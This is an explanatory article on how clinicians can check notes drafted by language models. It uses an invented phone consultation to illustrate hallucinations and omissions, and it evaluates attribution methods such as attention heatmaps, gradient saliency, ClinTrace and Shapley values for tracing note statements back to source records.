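# Explaining AI-written clinical text and helping clinicians check it

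## What a clinician has to check in AI-written text

Clinical documentation is the record that doctors, nurses and other clinicians keep of what a patient reported, what the examination and tests found, and what the clinician decided. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, now draft a growing part of it. A clinician then has to read and correct the draft. Two lines of research try to help with this, one by tracing which parts of the input influenced the model and the other by building displays that show the evidence for each statement.

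Some drafts come from an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes a visit note or a letter. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, followed 100 clinicians at an Australian hospital service who used a scribe in 7,499 consultations. Other tools work from the chart, meaning everything the hospital has stored about the patient. Epic, a large vendor of electronic record systems, offers both kinds. Its *AI for Clinicians* lists documentation drafted from conversations, discharge summaries of hospital stays, and short summaries of an inpatient's recent data. Some hospitals have built their own tools. Stanford's ChatEHR had 1,450 users among roughly 7,000 eligible clinicians by mid-January 2026, according to a news story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). Yuksel (2025),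 in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used in its first five months of hospital-wide use, mostly to find information and help with documentation.

A drafted note joins the record when a clinician signs it. By signing, the clinician vouches that the note is complete and accurate, according to *how probabilistic drafting is reshaping clinical accountability* in the newsletter AI Health Pulse. Courts and regulators look at the signed record, regardless of how the text was produced. A chart summary that nobody signs needs the same careful reading, because someone will act on it. Completeness and accuracy need separate checks, since a draft can have one without the other.

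### How a model produces a note

A language model writes a note one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In symbols, the model computes

$$p(w_t \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the next word, $w_1$ to $w_{t-1}$ are the words already written, and $s$ is the input: the developer's instructions together with the source record, which is the transcript, chart or report that the note is supposed to reflect. A third influence sits inside $p$ itself. Training has set the numbers that turn any given text into probabilities, and those numbers carry habits. If thousands of notes about coughs go on to report a clear chest, then "chest clear" becomes a likely continuation of a note about a cough, whether or not anyone examined this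 patient. Nothing in the procedure compares the finished sentence with the record.

Instructions are just more text in $s$, so they shift the probabilities but don't guarantee that the model will comply. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency-department notes and told it to add nothing that was missing from the original. Reviewers still found invented information in 42 of the summaries. Random word choice is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had set the model to take the most probable word each time. GPT-4 most commonly invented information where de-identification had blanked out parts of the original notes, filling the gaps with something plausible, such as "headache".

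### A telephone consultation

In this invented example, a patient with a cough phones a doctor, software transcribes the call, and a language model drafts the note. The table summarizes each line of the transcript.

| Transcript of the call | Generated note |
|---|---|
| T1. Cough for ten days | N1. Cough 10 days, no fever |
| T2. No fever | (also in N1) |
| T3. Patient takes warfarin | N2. Takes warfarin |
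| T4. Penicillin once caused a rash | (nothing) |
| T5. Doctor: "I can't listen to your chest today" | N3. Chest clear on auscultation |
| T6. Start doxycycline, INR blood test on Friday | N4. Start doxycycline, INR on Monday |

Auscultation is listening to the body through a stethoscope, which a clinician can't do over an ordinary phone call. Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of clots and too much causes bleeding, so clinicians adjust the dose using a blood test, the INR (international normalised ratio), which rises as the blood clots more slowly. Doxycycline is an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect, so clinicians check the INR soon after the first doses of the antibiotic. A rash after penicillin may be a sign of allergy, which any later prescriber would want to know about.

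The transcript supports N1 and N2. N3 is a hallucination, a statement in the generated note that the source record does not support. The model invented an examination, and a colleague who sees the patient a week later may think pneumonia is less likely because of it.

N4 is a less obvious kind of hallucination, an altered fact. The doctor did order the test, and the transcript has the right day, but the note has the wrong one. Reviewers can easily miss altered facts because most of the sentence is right. A doctor who remembers ordering an INR can glance at N4, recognise it and move on, and the patient then waits three more days for a test meant to catch a rising bleeding risk early.

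T4 is missing from the note. This is an omission, meaning that the generated note leaves out a clinically relevant fact in the source record. Doxycycline is not a penicillin, so today's prescription is safe in that respect. The harm would come later, if another clinician read the note, saw no allergy and prescribed amoxicillin. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, argues that leaving out safety-critical information, such as a contraindication (a reason to avoid a treatment), may do as much harm as fabricating something. Omissions also escape the most natural way of checking, which is to look up each line of the note in the transcript. A reviewer who does this for N1 to N4 will catch N3 and N4 but will still sign a note that omits the rash, because no line mentions it.

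Researchers draw these boundaries differently, which affects how to read their error rates. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted any note sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination (1.47% of note sentences). They counted omissions as a share of transcript sentences (3.45%), so the two percentages have different denominators. Williams and colleagues defined hallucination more narrowly. They called an error an inaccuracy if the correct value was in the original, and a hallucination if it was not. By that rule, N4 is an inaccuracy. N3 could be either, because the transcript contains no finding about the chest, but T5 contradicts the claim that anyone listened to it.

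A statement can also be supported by the transcript and still be false. If the patient misremembered and the cough began three weeks ago, the transcript still supports N1. Eyal Klang, who leads generative AI at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, told HIT Consultant (2026) that current models can treat confident medical language as true even when it is clearly wrong, so a summary may well repeat a mistake that was already in the chart.

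A statement can also be correct without being supported by the source. Many of the follow-up instructions that GPT-4 invented in the emergency-department study were appropriate for the patient, but nothing in the original note indicated that anyone had given them. The Australian doctors told Memon and colleagues that they had to add information to the scribe's draft that they had read in the chart or never said aloud. Those additions may be correct, but a program that compared the final note only with the transcript would mark them all as unsupported.

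### Where the errors fall

The emergency-department study tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its error rates are out of date. Its findings about where errors occurred in the summaries are less dated. Two emergency-medicine residents compared each summary with its original note, section by section. Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part that sets out treatment and follow-up. Omissions were concentrated in the physical examination (20% of GPT-4's summaries) and the history of the presenting complaint (10%).

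This pattern fits how the models write. Plans are full of stock phrases, and the inventions there looked like stock phrases: outpatient appointments that nobody had arranged (11 cases) and advice on when to return to the emergency department (7 cases). Examination findings are long lists of details, and a summariser has to drop some of them, which here included a murmur and a laceration. Reviewers also agreed least often about omissions (91.9% of the time before discussion, compared with 95.8% for inaccuracies), presumably because relevance is a matter of judgement.

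Most of the errors were minor. Williams and colleagues report an average potential harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, with omissions (0.67) scoring higher than hallucinations (0.42). A few errors were serious. In the worst case, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. One physician assigned all the scores after the fact, so the ranking of error types is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to treat omissions as less serious than hallucinations.

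Omissions were also the most common problem in a more recent pilot. In a synopsis of a 2026 *JAMA Network Open* study, the medical reference service epocrates reports missing information at 25%, factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%. Some of the missing events had happened after the model wrote its overnight draft, and some of the missing results were in laboratory or pathology systems outside the clinical notes. Only the remaining omissions, where the model failed to pick out details as important, were summarising errors.

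The largest current measurement of a deployed tool comes from a medRxiv preprint by Bodanki and colleagues (August 2026). They evaluated Epic IP Insights, which summarises an inpatient's chart inside the record system, using 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters at a health system with seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main figures. The researchers built an automated detector that splits a summary into "atomic content units", the smallest statements one can check separately; N1 above would make two, one for the cough and one for the fever. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared its results with physicians' judgements on 5 more. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations, or about seven in a typical summary of sixty units.

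The reliability of the 11.79% hallucination rate depends on the detector. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units in the validation set, but the 3% on which they disagreed is a quarter the size of a 12% hallucination rate. A quarter of the flags could be wrong if every disagreement was a false alarm, and the true rate would be higher than reported if they were all misses. Five summaries are too few to tell which. The website's claim that the tool "fabricated" nearly one fact in eight is therefore too strong, particularly because the overall rate counts a wrong date and an invented symptom together. The figure doesn't conflict with the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found, since they had doctors judge whole sentences from short consultations.

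Two other results may matter more to someone reading such a summary. First, the tool drew on a mean of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital charts contain a lot of old and repetitive material, so a low share is not an omission in itself, but the summary will miss a penicillin rash recorded only in a note the tool didn't use. Second, the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries and found that the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs, so a clinician who has checked the first version has to check the second from scratch.

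### Trust and reliance

Bodanki and colleagues also surveyed the clinicians. Nearly all (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Despite the word "relying", the second figure measures trust, meaning what readers say or believe about a text. Reliance is whether they accept, edit or discard the text, and measuring it requires observing how they edit. A questionnaire can measure trust fairly directly. For example, the 2026 survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* asked healthcare professionals whether they worry about factual errors.

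A clinician can doubt AI-written text and still accept it because they don't remember the conversation well enough and have too little time to check. A doctor in the Australian trial described finding a passage in the draft and being unable to remember whether the conversation had taken place: "I'm just trusting what it wrote down." The same doctor complained that double-checking could take as long as writing the note.

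Editing behaviour is informative only alongside a count of the errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions in which residents, the doctors still in training, edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones. Taken alone, that could mean the drafts were better. But the senior physicians who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that AI had drafted. Light editing of a text with more mistakes in it is what one would expect from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. (How often clinicians miss errors under test conditions is a matter for controlled experiments.)

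The amount of editing is also a poor measure of its quality. The abstract of the Australian trial reports that clinicians accepted 58% of scribe outputs "without modification", but that figure is a score for word overlap between the draft and the final note, calculated on 21 pairs. One excerpt scored slightly higher, at 0.624, even though the doctor had made a substantive change by adding an instruction to continue a daily antibiotic until surgery. In the phone consultation, correcting "Monday" to "Friday" changes only one word and would barely affect the score, but it could prevent a bleed.

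A lack of feedback from users is also weak evidence. At the European university hospital, feedback on the assistant dropped after it moved from pilot to routine use, which Yuksel interprets as a decline in voluntary reporting. Ideally, the reader would change N3 and N4, add the rash and leave the other two statements alone. Rewriting the whole note would also remove the errors, but the draft would then save no time.

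### Two questions about one sentence

A doctor who pauses at "chest clear on auscultation" might ask what made the model write it, or whether the record supports it. The first question is about causes inside a computation. The second is about evidence, and someone with the transcript can answer it without knowing anything about the model. Both kinds of answer are called explanations, which causes a good deal of confusion.

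Suppose a perfect method existed for the first question. Applied to N3, it might show that two things drove the sentence, the words "listen" and "chest" in T5 and a tendency, learned in training, to follow a cough with a normal examination. The screen would then highlight T5. This highlight is an input attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. By assumption it is also a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what drove the model's output, whether or not that output is true. N3 is still false, but a hurried doctor could easily mistake the highlight for a citation, because the note has a chest finding and the highlighted line mentions the chest. Only reading T5 reveals that the doctor never listened to the chest. Similarly, the attribution for N4 would correctly point to T6, but the day in N4 would still be wrong.

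A statement can also be correct even if the model didn't base it on what the patient said. The model may have written "no fever" out of habit, and would then have written it even if the patient had never mentioned fever. A faithful explanation would expose this habit, and developers should worry about it because it will produce a false statement in another patient's note. But the doctor signing this note needs only T2, where the patient denies having a fever, to confirm the statement.

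So the first question is mainly for the people who build and maintain these tools. Knowing what drives an output helps them change it, though they can often improve it by trial and error. Asgari and colleagues reworked their prompt, partly by telling the model to write "unknown" where the transcript lacked the information, and major hallucinations across 25 notes fell from four to one. The clinician has to ask the second question of every statement and search the record for anything missing from the note. An attribution could still help indirectly if it led the clinician to the right passage. It helps less with omissions, because it can score only text that the model received. If a tool draws on 5.8% of a patient's notes, a fact that appears only in the other 94.2% gets no score.

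## Attention and gradient heatmaps

The perfect attribution method imagined for N3 does not exist. Real methods only estimate each word's influence, and software usually shows the estimates as a heatmap, with deeper colour on the words that score higher. Most heatmaps use either attention weights or gradients. The model computes attention weights anyway as it writes. Gradients require extra computation and measure how sensitive the output is to each input word.

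### What the colours stand for

Current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, the position where the next word will go has a query vector $q$, and each position $i$ that the model can read has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Comparing the query with the keys gives the attention weights

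$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the layer passes on the weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. If "listen" in T5 has a weight of 0.3 while the model writes "clear", the value vector for "listen" gets 30% of the weight in that sum.

An attention heatmap shows how much weight the model gave each word, which is not quite the same as how much each word influenced the next one. A position with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is small. A word can also act indirectly, through other positions that attended to it in an earlier layer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons not to treat raw attention as a measure of influence. There are also many sets of weights to choose from,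 because each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads produces 784 sets of weights for every word it writes.

Gradient saliency starts from the output. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the word to be explained, for instance the log-probability that the model gives to "clear", and let $x_j$ be the vector for input word $j$. The saliency of that word is

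$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

or how fast the score changes as $x_j$ changes. Since $x_j$ has many components, the software has to boil the result down to one number, for example by taking the gradient's length or by multiplying it with the input. Strong colour on "chest" then means that a slight change to the vector for "chest" would noticeably change the probability of "clear".

The catch is that the change has to be slight. Pramanik and colleagues point out that a gradient can be almost zero where a larger change would matter a great deal. Take the function $\log(1+e^z)$. At $z=-10$ its slope is about 0.00005, so a gradient map would leave this input blank, yet raising $z$ to 10 lifts the function from almost nothing to 10. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, summarises two common repairs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the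 input. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients on a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

This method gave the most reliable results in the *GrAInS* tests, but two reasonable choices of neutral baseline can give different heatmaps for the same word.

### From one label to a whole note

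Many of these methods were developed alongside classifiers, which give one answer per text. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent clinical example. The models rated a risk as HIGH or LOW, and the researchers explained a single number, the log of the ratio of the probability of HIGH to the probability of LOW. Explaining a single number produces a single map, which shows which words push the model towards HIGH or LOW. Even so, the researchers offered their maps only as illustrations.

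A generated note has no such number. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes each word as a separate small classification, with the whole vocabulary as the possible answers. N3 needs at least four maps, and a note of 200 words needs 200. That is too many to read, so the software merges them, usually by adding up the maps for each sentence. In N4 this hides the error. Only "Monday" is wrong, and the maps for the other five words, which agree with the transcript, will dominate the total.

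The HIGH-or-LOW setting also has a built-in contrast. For N4, the useful contrast would be "Monday" against "Friday". One could compute that ratio, but choosing it requires knowing that Friday is the right day, and a reader who knows that no longer needs the heatmap.

The words the model has already written also influence the next one. After "Chest clear on", the word "auscultation" is easy to predict, so much of its score is attributed to the note itself and little to the transcript. Software that colours only the transcript usually discards the note's share. Walker and Ewetz instead trace that share back to the transcript lines that influenced the earlier words. Suppose 0.8 of the score for "auscultation" comes from "clear" and 0.2 from T5, while the score for "clear" comes half from T5 and half from T1, the line about the cough. The usual procedure reports only the 0.2 for T5. Tracing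 the rest back gives T5 a score of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ and T1 a score of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, which shows that the cough played some part in the invented examination.

This correction beat plain summing in all 80 comparisons that Walker and Ewetz report for their main deletion tests, by 11% to 16% on average. The tests used small models on fact-listing, arithmetic and multi-step questions, none of them clinical. The correction also sets negative scores to zero before passing anything back, because negative credit made the sums unstable. This is a problem for T5, where "can't" presumably made a normal chest finding less likely. A map that shows only positive influence would leave uncoloured the word the doctor most needs to see.

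### The 2019 dispute

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions well before language models wrote clinical notes. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They tested classifiers built on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries. When the task was to identify a diabetes code, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.38 or 0.47, depending on the class (1 would mean identical rankings). In a scathing film review, they could shift attention from "waste" to "was" with essentially the same prediction.

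Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to swapping the attention weights. A trained model computes its own weights and would not have produced the ones an experimenter substitutes. They also held that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. As a fairer test, they trained entire models to reach the same predictions with different attention, then checked whether the weights helped a simpler classifier. On the diabetes task, that classifier reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the substitutes (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). On an anaemia task, the substitutes did as well as the originals. Neither side tested a model that writes free text, so for generated notes the dispute is mostly a reason to test each method on the model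 in question.

### Testing a heatmap by deletion

The usual test is to interfere with the input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence by removal: a passage influenced a sentence if the model becomes less likely to write the sentence once the passage is gone. To grade a heatmap, they remove the $k$ passages that it scores highest and compute

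$$\text{drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{-k})$$

where $Y$ is the generated sentence, $X$ is the full input and $X_{-k}$ is the input without those passages. A bigger drop means a more faithful heatmap. For N3, one would remove T5 and recalculate the probability of "Chest clear on auscultation". If the probability barely moves whichever line goes, the sentence probably came from habit, unless several lines can stand in for one another. (Shapley values deal with such stand-ins by averaging over many combinations of removals.)

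The opposite test keeps only the high-scoring passages and checks whether the sentence remains likely. Researchers call success on the deletion test "comprehensiveness" and success on this test "sufficiency".

Both tests can mislead because text with gaps in it is unlike the model's training data. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Replacing a passage with an average vector lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.70 per token whichever passage was replaced, making each token about five times less likely. With blank tokens as the filler, the drop was 0.03, which suggests that the larger drop came from the average vector itself rather than from the loss of the passage.

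A gentler version of the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its heatmap score, so a word scoring 0.9 is kept in about nine trials out of ten. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favours methods that produce high scores. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so these methods keep more of the text and the output changes less. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62, and attention and the standard gradient methods kept 17 to 21. Random scores came second out of eight on sufficiency, ahead of attention and every established gradient method. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected test as part of the case for their own method, so that part of their ranking is now doubtful.

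Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same share of words, $\pi$. It raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. The order of the words stays the same. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, scores of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04 become 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the expected number of surviving words rises from about 1 to 1.5. They repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

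In the corrected comparison, no method was consistently best on sufficiency. On one of two small models, attention scored 0.493, the four standard gradient methods scored between 0.500 and 0.505, and random scores got 0.427. The order changed on the other small model, and attention came first on a model with 70 billion parameters. On deletion, Grad-ELLM had the best average on all three models. Random scores did surprisingly well on deletion, beating attention on one of the small models and at least two standard gradient methods on each of the other two models.

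Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether this is because models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the top of the ranking is wrong. Either explanation is a reason to doubt a heatmap that colours a dozen words in a long transcript. Still, the colours aren't just noise. An older test deletes whole words in rank order and counts how often the model's answer flips, and on one small model attention scored 0.276 against 0.231 for random scores. These results come from film reviews, yes-or-no questions and short general texts, so the same ranking may not hold for clinical notes.

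### The case for attention

Calibrating attention makes it a much better guide to which text a model used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that plain averages over all heads are accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others, which they attribute to differences between heads. When a model answered a question about field goals in an American football report, one head concentrated on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient, learned from random deletions on a set of training examples. It then needs no deletions for a new text, yet it performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for each one, with far less computation.

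OmniTrace is simpler still. It handles text, images, audio and video by averaging the attention in the last third of the layers and adding up the weight that falls on each passage, image or second of recording. Yan and colleagues compared it with leave-one-out, which hides each piece of the input in turn and took 16 to 41 extra runs of the model per question. On the model they used for development, OmniTrace achieved 77% to 96% of leave-one-out's effect in the deletion test without any extra runs. For 90% of correctly answered questions about documents, the passage or image it ranked highest was one that annotators had marked as evidence. This is the most encouraging result here for a clinician who wants to find the relevant line in a long record.

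On documents with a second model, the same settings achieved only 23% of leave-one-out's effect. Learning the head weights, as AT2 does, raised that to 96%, so the information was there but in other heads. The pooling method also mattered. A variant that traced each word to its single most-attended position and then counted votes worked about as well as OmniTrace on audio and documents with the first model, but lost 86% of its effect on audio with the second. So if a vendor changes the model behind a documentation tool, someone has to redo the calibration. OmniTrace also favours long passages, because they collect more attention.

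These results all concern which passage the model used. How strongly the model attended to its sources was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. In one model, a low share of attention on the recording flagged wrong answers to audio questions, but this did not work for the other types of input or for a second model.

### ClinTrace on the telephone consultation

ClinTrace bets on that kind of signal for clinical text. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, a paper with the same first author as *OmniTrace*, use attention both to cite sources and to flag sentences that may be unsupported. The procedure has five steps:

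1. Split the source into sentences, here T1 to T6.
2. For each token that the model writes, average the attention weights over all layers and heads.
3. Add up the averaged weights within each source sentence, and assign the token to the sentence with the largest total. That total is the token's confidence.
4. Cite each source sentence that wins at least a set share of the tokens in the generated sentence.
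5. Combine the confidences, for example by averaging them, into a groundedness score for the generated sentence.

For N3, with invented numbers of a realistic size and one token per word, this might give:

| Word in N3 | Winning source sentence | Attention on that sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | T5 | 0.030 |
| clear | T5 | 0.020 |
| on | T6 | 0.010 |
| auscultation | T5 | 0.028 |

T5 gets three of the four votes, so it becomes the citation. The groundedness score is the average of the last column, 0.022. The numbers are small because the model spreads its attention over its whole context, including the instructions and the words it has already generated.

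A low score means that no source sentence attracted much attention, so it is suited to detecting invented details. In one of the paper's examples, a summary attributed a patient's infertility to polycystic ovary syndrome, which neither patient nor doctor had mentioned. That sentence had the lowest score in its summary, 0.016. The score is less suited to errors like N3, which drew on a source sentence but reversed its meaning, and N4, which drew on the right sentence but changed the day. In a similar case from the paper, a radiology report described two collections of fluid around the lungs, one smaller than before and one unchanged, and the model merged them into "stable or decreased". The merged sentence scored 0.022, the same as a supported sentence about the heart in the same summary.

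Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on summaries of 1,662 doctor–patient dialogues and 1,603 chest X-ray reports, using the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B and the medically tuned HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. A third model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the correct source sentences and judged whether the source supported each generated sentence. The researchers checked 100 of its labels by hand but did not report how often they agreed with them.

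ClinTrace matched sentences to their sources well on text-only material. With the general model, its F1 score out of 100 was 92 for radiology and 88 for dialogue. With the medical model, the scores were 97 and 94. Identifying the exact set of sources was harder, and ClinTrace did so for about 60% of dialogue sentences with either model. The judge's instructions were to include any sentence that the generated text paraphrases or depends on, so T5 could well count as a correct source for N3. A high F1 means that the link probably leads to the relevant place, but the clinician still has to read the source.

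ClinTrace worked less well for flagging unsupported sentences. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspect than a random supported one, was 0.77 with the medical model and 0.59 with the general one. Guessing would score 0.5. Simply comparing the meaning of each generated sentence with the source did about as well with the medical model (0.76) and better with the general one (0.70), and it doesn't require access to attention.

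The paper attributes the difference between the two models to medical tuning. That may be right, but the models also come from different generations of the Qwen family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The best way of combining the confidences was also chosen for each model after the results were known. Averaging worked best for the medical model but was close to guessing (0.52) for the general model, where only taking the maximum helped.

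Position in the text is another possible confounder. In the published examples, scores tend to fall from the first sentence of a summary to the last, which the ClinTrace paper attributes to attention spreading more thinly as the text grows. Invented statements in these examples also come late, as they did in the emergency-department summaries, where the plan had the most. Part of ClinTrace's success may therefore come from giving low scores to text near the end. A rule that always flags the last sentence would have been a useful comparison.

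### What withholding a fifth of the text achieves

The authors' proposed use is to withhold the sentences with the lowest scores, or highlight them for review. With the medical model, withholding the lowest 20% raises the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Those rates are per sentence, so they convert into counts for every 100 sentences generated:

| Sentences withheld | Unsupported sentences still shown | Supported sentences withheld |
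|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | 4 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 60 | 8 | 30 |

In the second row, about 16 of the 20 withheld sentences are unsupported, so a clinician who looks at the flags will usually find something wrong. The other 22 of the 38 unsupported sentences stay in the text. They make up 27% of what the clinician sees, and they now look as if they had passed a check. Withholding more text removes more of them but also hides correct statements, which creates omissions. With the general model, the supported share rises only from 62.2% to about 65%, and it falls below 62.2% when the tool withholds more than 80% of the text.

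These figures are rough. "Unsupported" includes sentences that are only partly unsupported, and the judge counted the bare heading "IMPRESSION:" as unsupported. Two such headings received some of the highest groundedness scores among the published examples, so ClinTrace would have left them in. The figures for the general model are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 58% of correctly sourced sentences and 42% of the others were supported, so the overall rate must be between 42% and 58%, but the paper gives it as 62.2%.

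A hospital may not be able to use attention and gradient methods, because they need access to the model's internals, and a model rented through an online interface typically returns only text. A vendor that runs its own model could build ClinTrace into its product. Four of the six authors work at Oracle Health, which sells electronic record systems and so has a commercial interest in the results. They acknowledge that no clinician has yet used the tool in a trial, and they present their results as evidence that the idea is feasible, not that the tool is ready.

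## Shapley-value explanations

A hospital that rents its model through an online interface can still run it on altered inputs. The simplest test is to remove one passage at a time, but this fails when two passages carry the same information, because the model can still use the one that remains. Shapley values address this by averaging a passage's effect over every combination of the other passages. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 in game theory to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Here the players are pieces of the source record, and the payoff measures how strongly the model favours a particular sentence of the note.

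### Dividing the credit

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ pieces, and let $v(S)$ be the payoff when the model sees only the pieces in the subset $S$. The Shapley value of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the amount that piece $i$ adds to $v$ when it joins one particular subset $S$. The fraction is a weight. If the pieces are given to the model one by one in a random order, it is the chance that the pieces in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average rise in $v$ when piece $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders.

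This example uses invented probabilities for N2, "Takes warfarin". The model writes the sentence with probability 0.1 given none of the transcript and 0.9 given only T3, where the patient mentions the drug. Given only T6, where the doctor orders an INR test, the probability is 0.5, because patients who get that test are usually on warfarin. Given both lines, it is 0.9. The other four lines have no effect.

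| Order of arrival | Added by T3 | Added by T6 |
|---|---|---|
| T3, then T6 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| T6, then T3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Removing one line at a time gives T3 a score of 0.4 and T6 a score of 0. These scores add up to only half of the 0.8 that the transcript contributed, and they don't show that the model could have guessed the drug from the blood test.

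Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four requirements. Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole gain, here 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Symmetry means that two pieces get equal credit if they add the same amount to every subset. The null-player requirement means that a piece gets no credit if it never changes the payoff. Linearity means that if a payoff is the sum of two others, each piece's value is the sum of its values for those two. Software can therefore add up the scores for single words to get a score for a sentence.

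Symmetry matters for hospital charts because they contain so much copied text. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the sentences of a prompt, points out that duplicates get equal credit. If a chart mentioned warfarin twice and either mention alone raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, each would get 0.4. Removing them one at a time would give both zero, because the other mention would still be there. With fifty copies, each would get only 0.016, so the most repeated fact in the chart may get the faintest highlighting.

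### Choices that generated text forces

The four requirements govern the arithmetic once someone has defined the players and the payoff. For a generated note, neither definition is obvious.

A player can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Sentences suit a transcript of six lines, but a single score for T5 hides the opposing effects of "can't", which probably makes N3 less likely, and of "listen" and "chest", which probably make it more likely. Scoring each word would separate these effects but require many more players. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compromise by scoring sentences first and then splitting only a few into phrases or words. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) treats each retrieved document as a player, which is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

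When a piece of the input is removed, software can leave a gap, insert a mask symbol or have another model write a filler. This choice can change the scores considerably, as it does in deletion tests. Removing every piece doesn't produce a neutral state, because a language model still writes something when its input is empty. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses that response as its reference point.

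The payoff has to be a single number, but a note is text. If the software can read the model's probabilities, it can use the probability of the original sentence. *ContextCite* (2024) defines this as the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. For example, twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. However, using logarithms changes how the credit is divided. For N2, the values on a log scale are 1.39 for T3 and 0.80 for T6, so T6's share rises from 25% to 37%, even though the model and the transcript are the same.

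If the interface returns only text, the software has to generate a new note for each subset and measure how similar it is to the original. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the words in the two texts, giving more weight to rarer words. Naudot and colleagues compare embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. Changing "Monday" to "Friday" in N4 would barely affect either measure.

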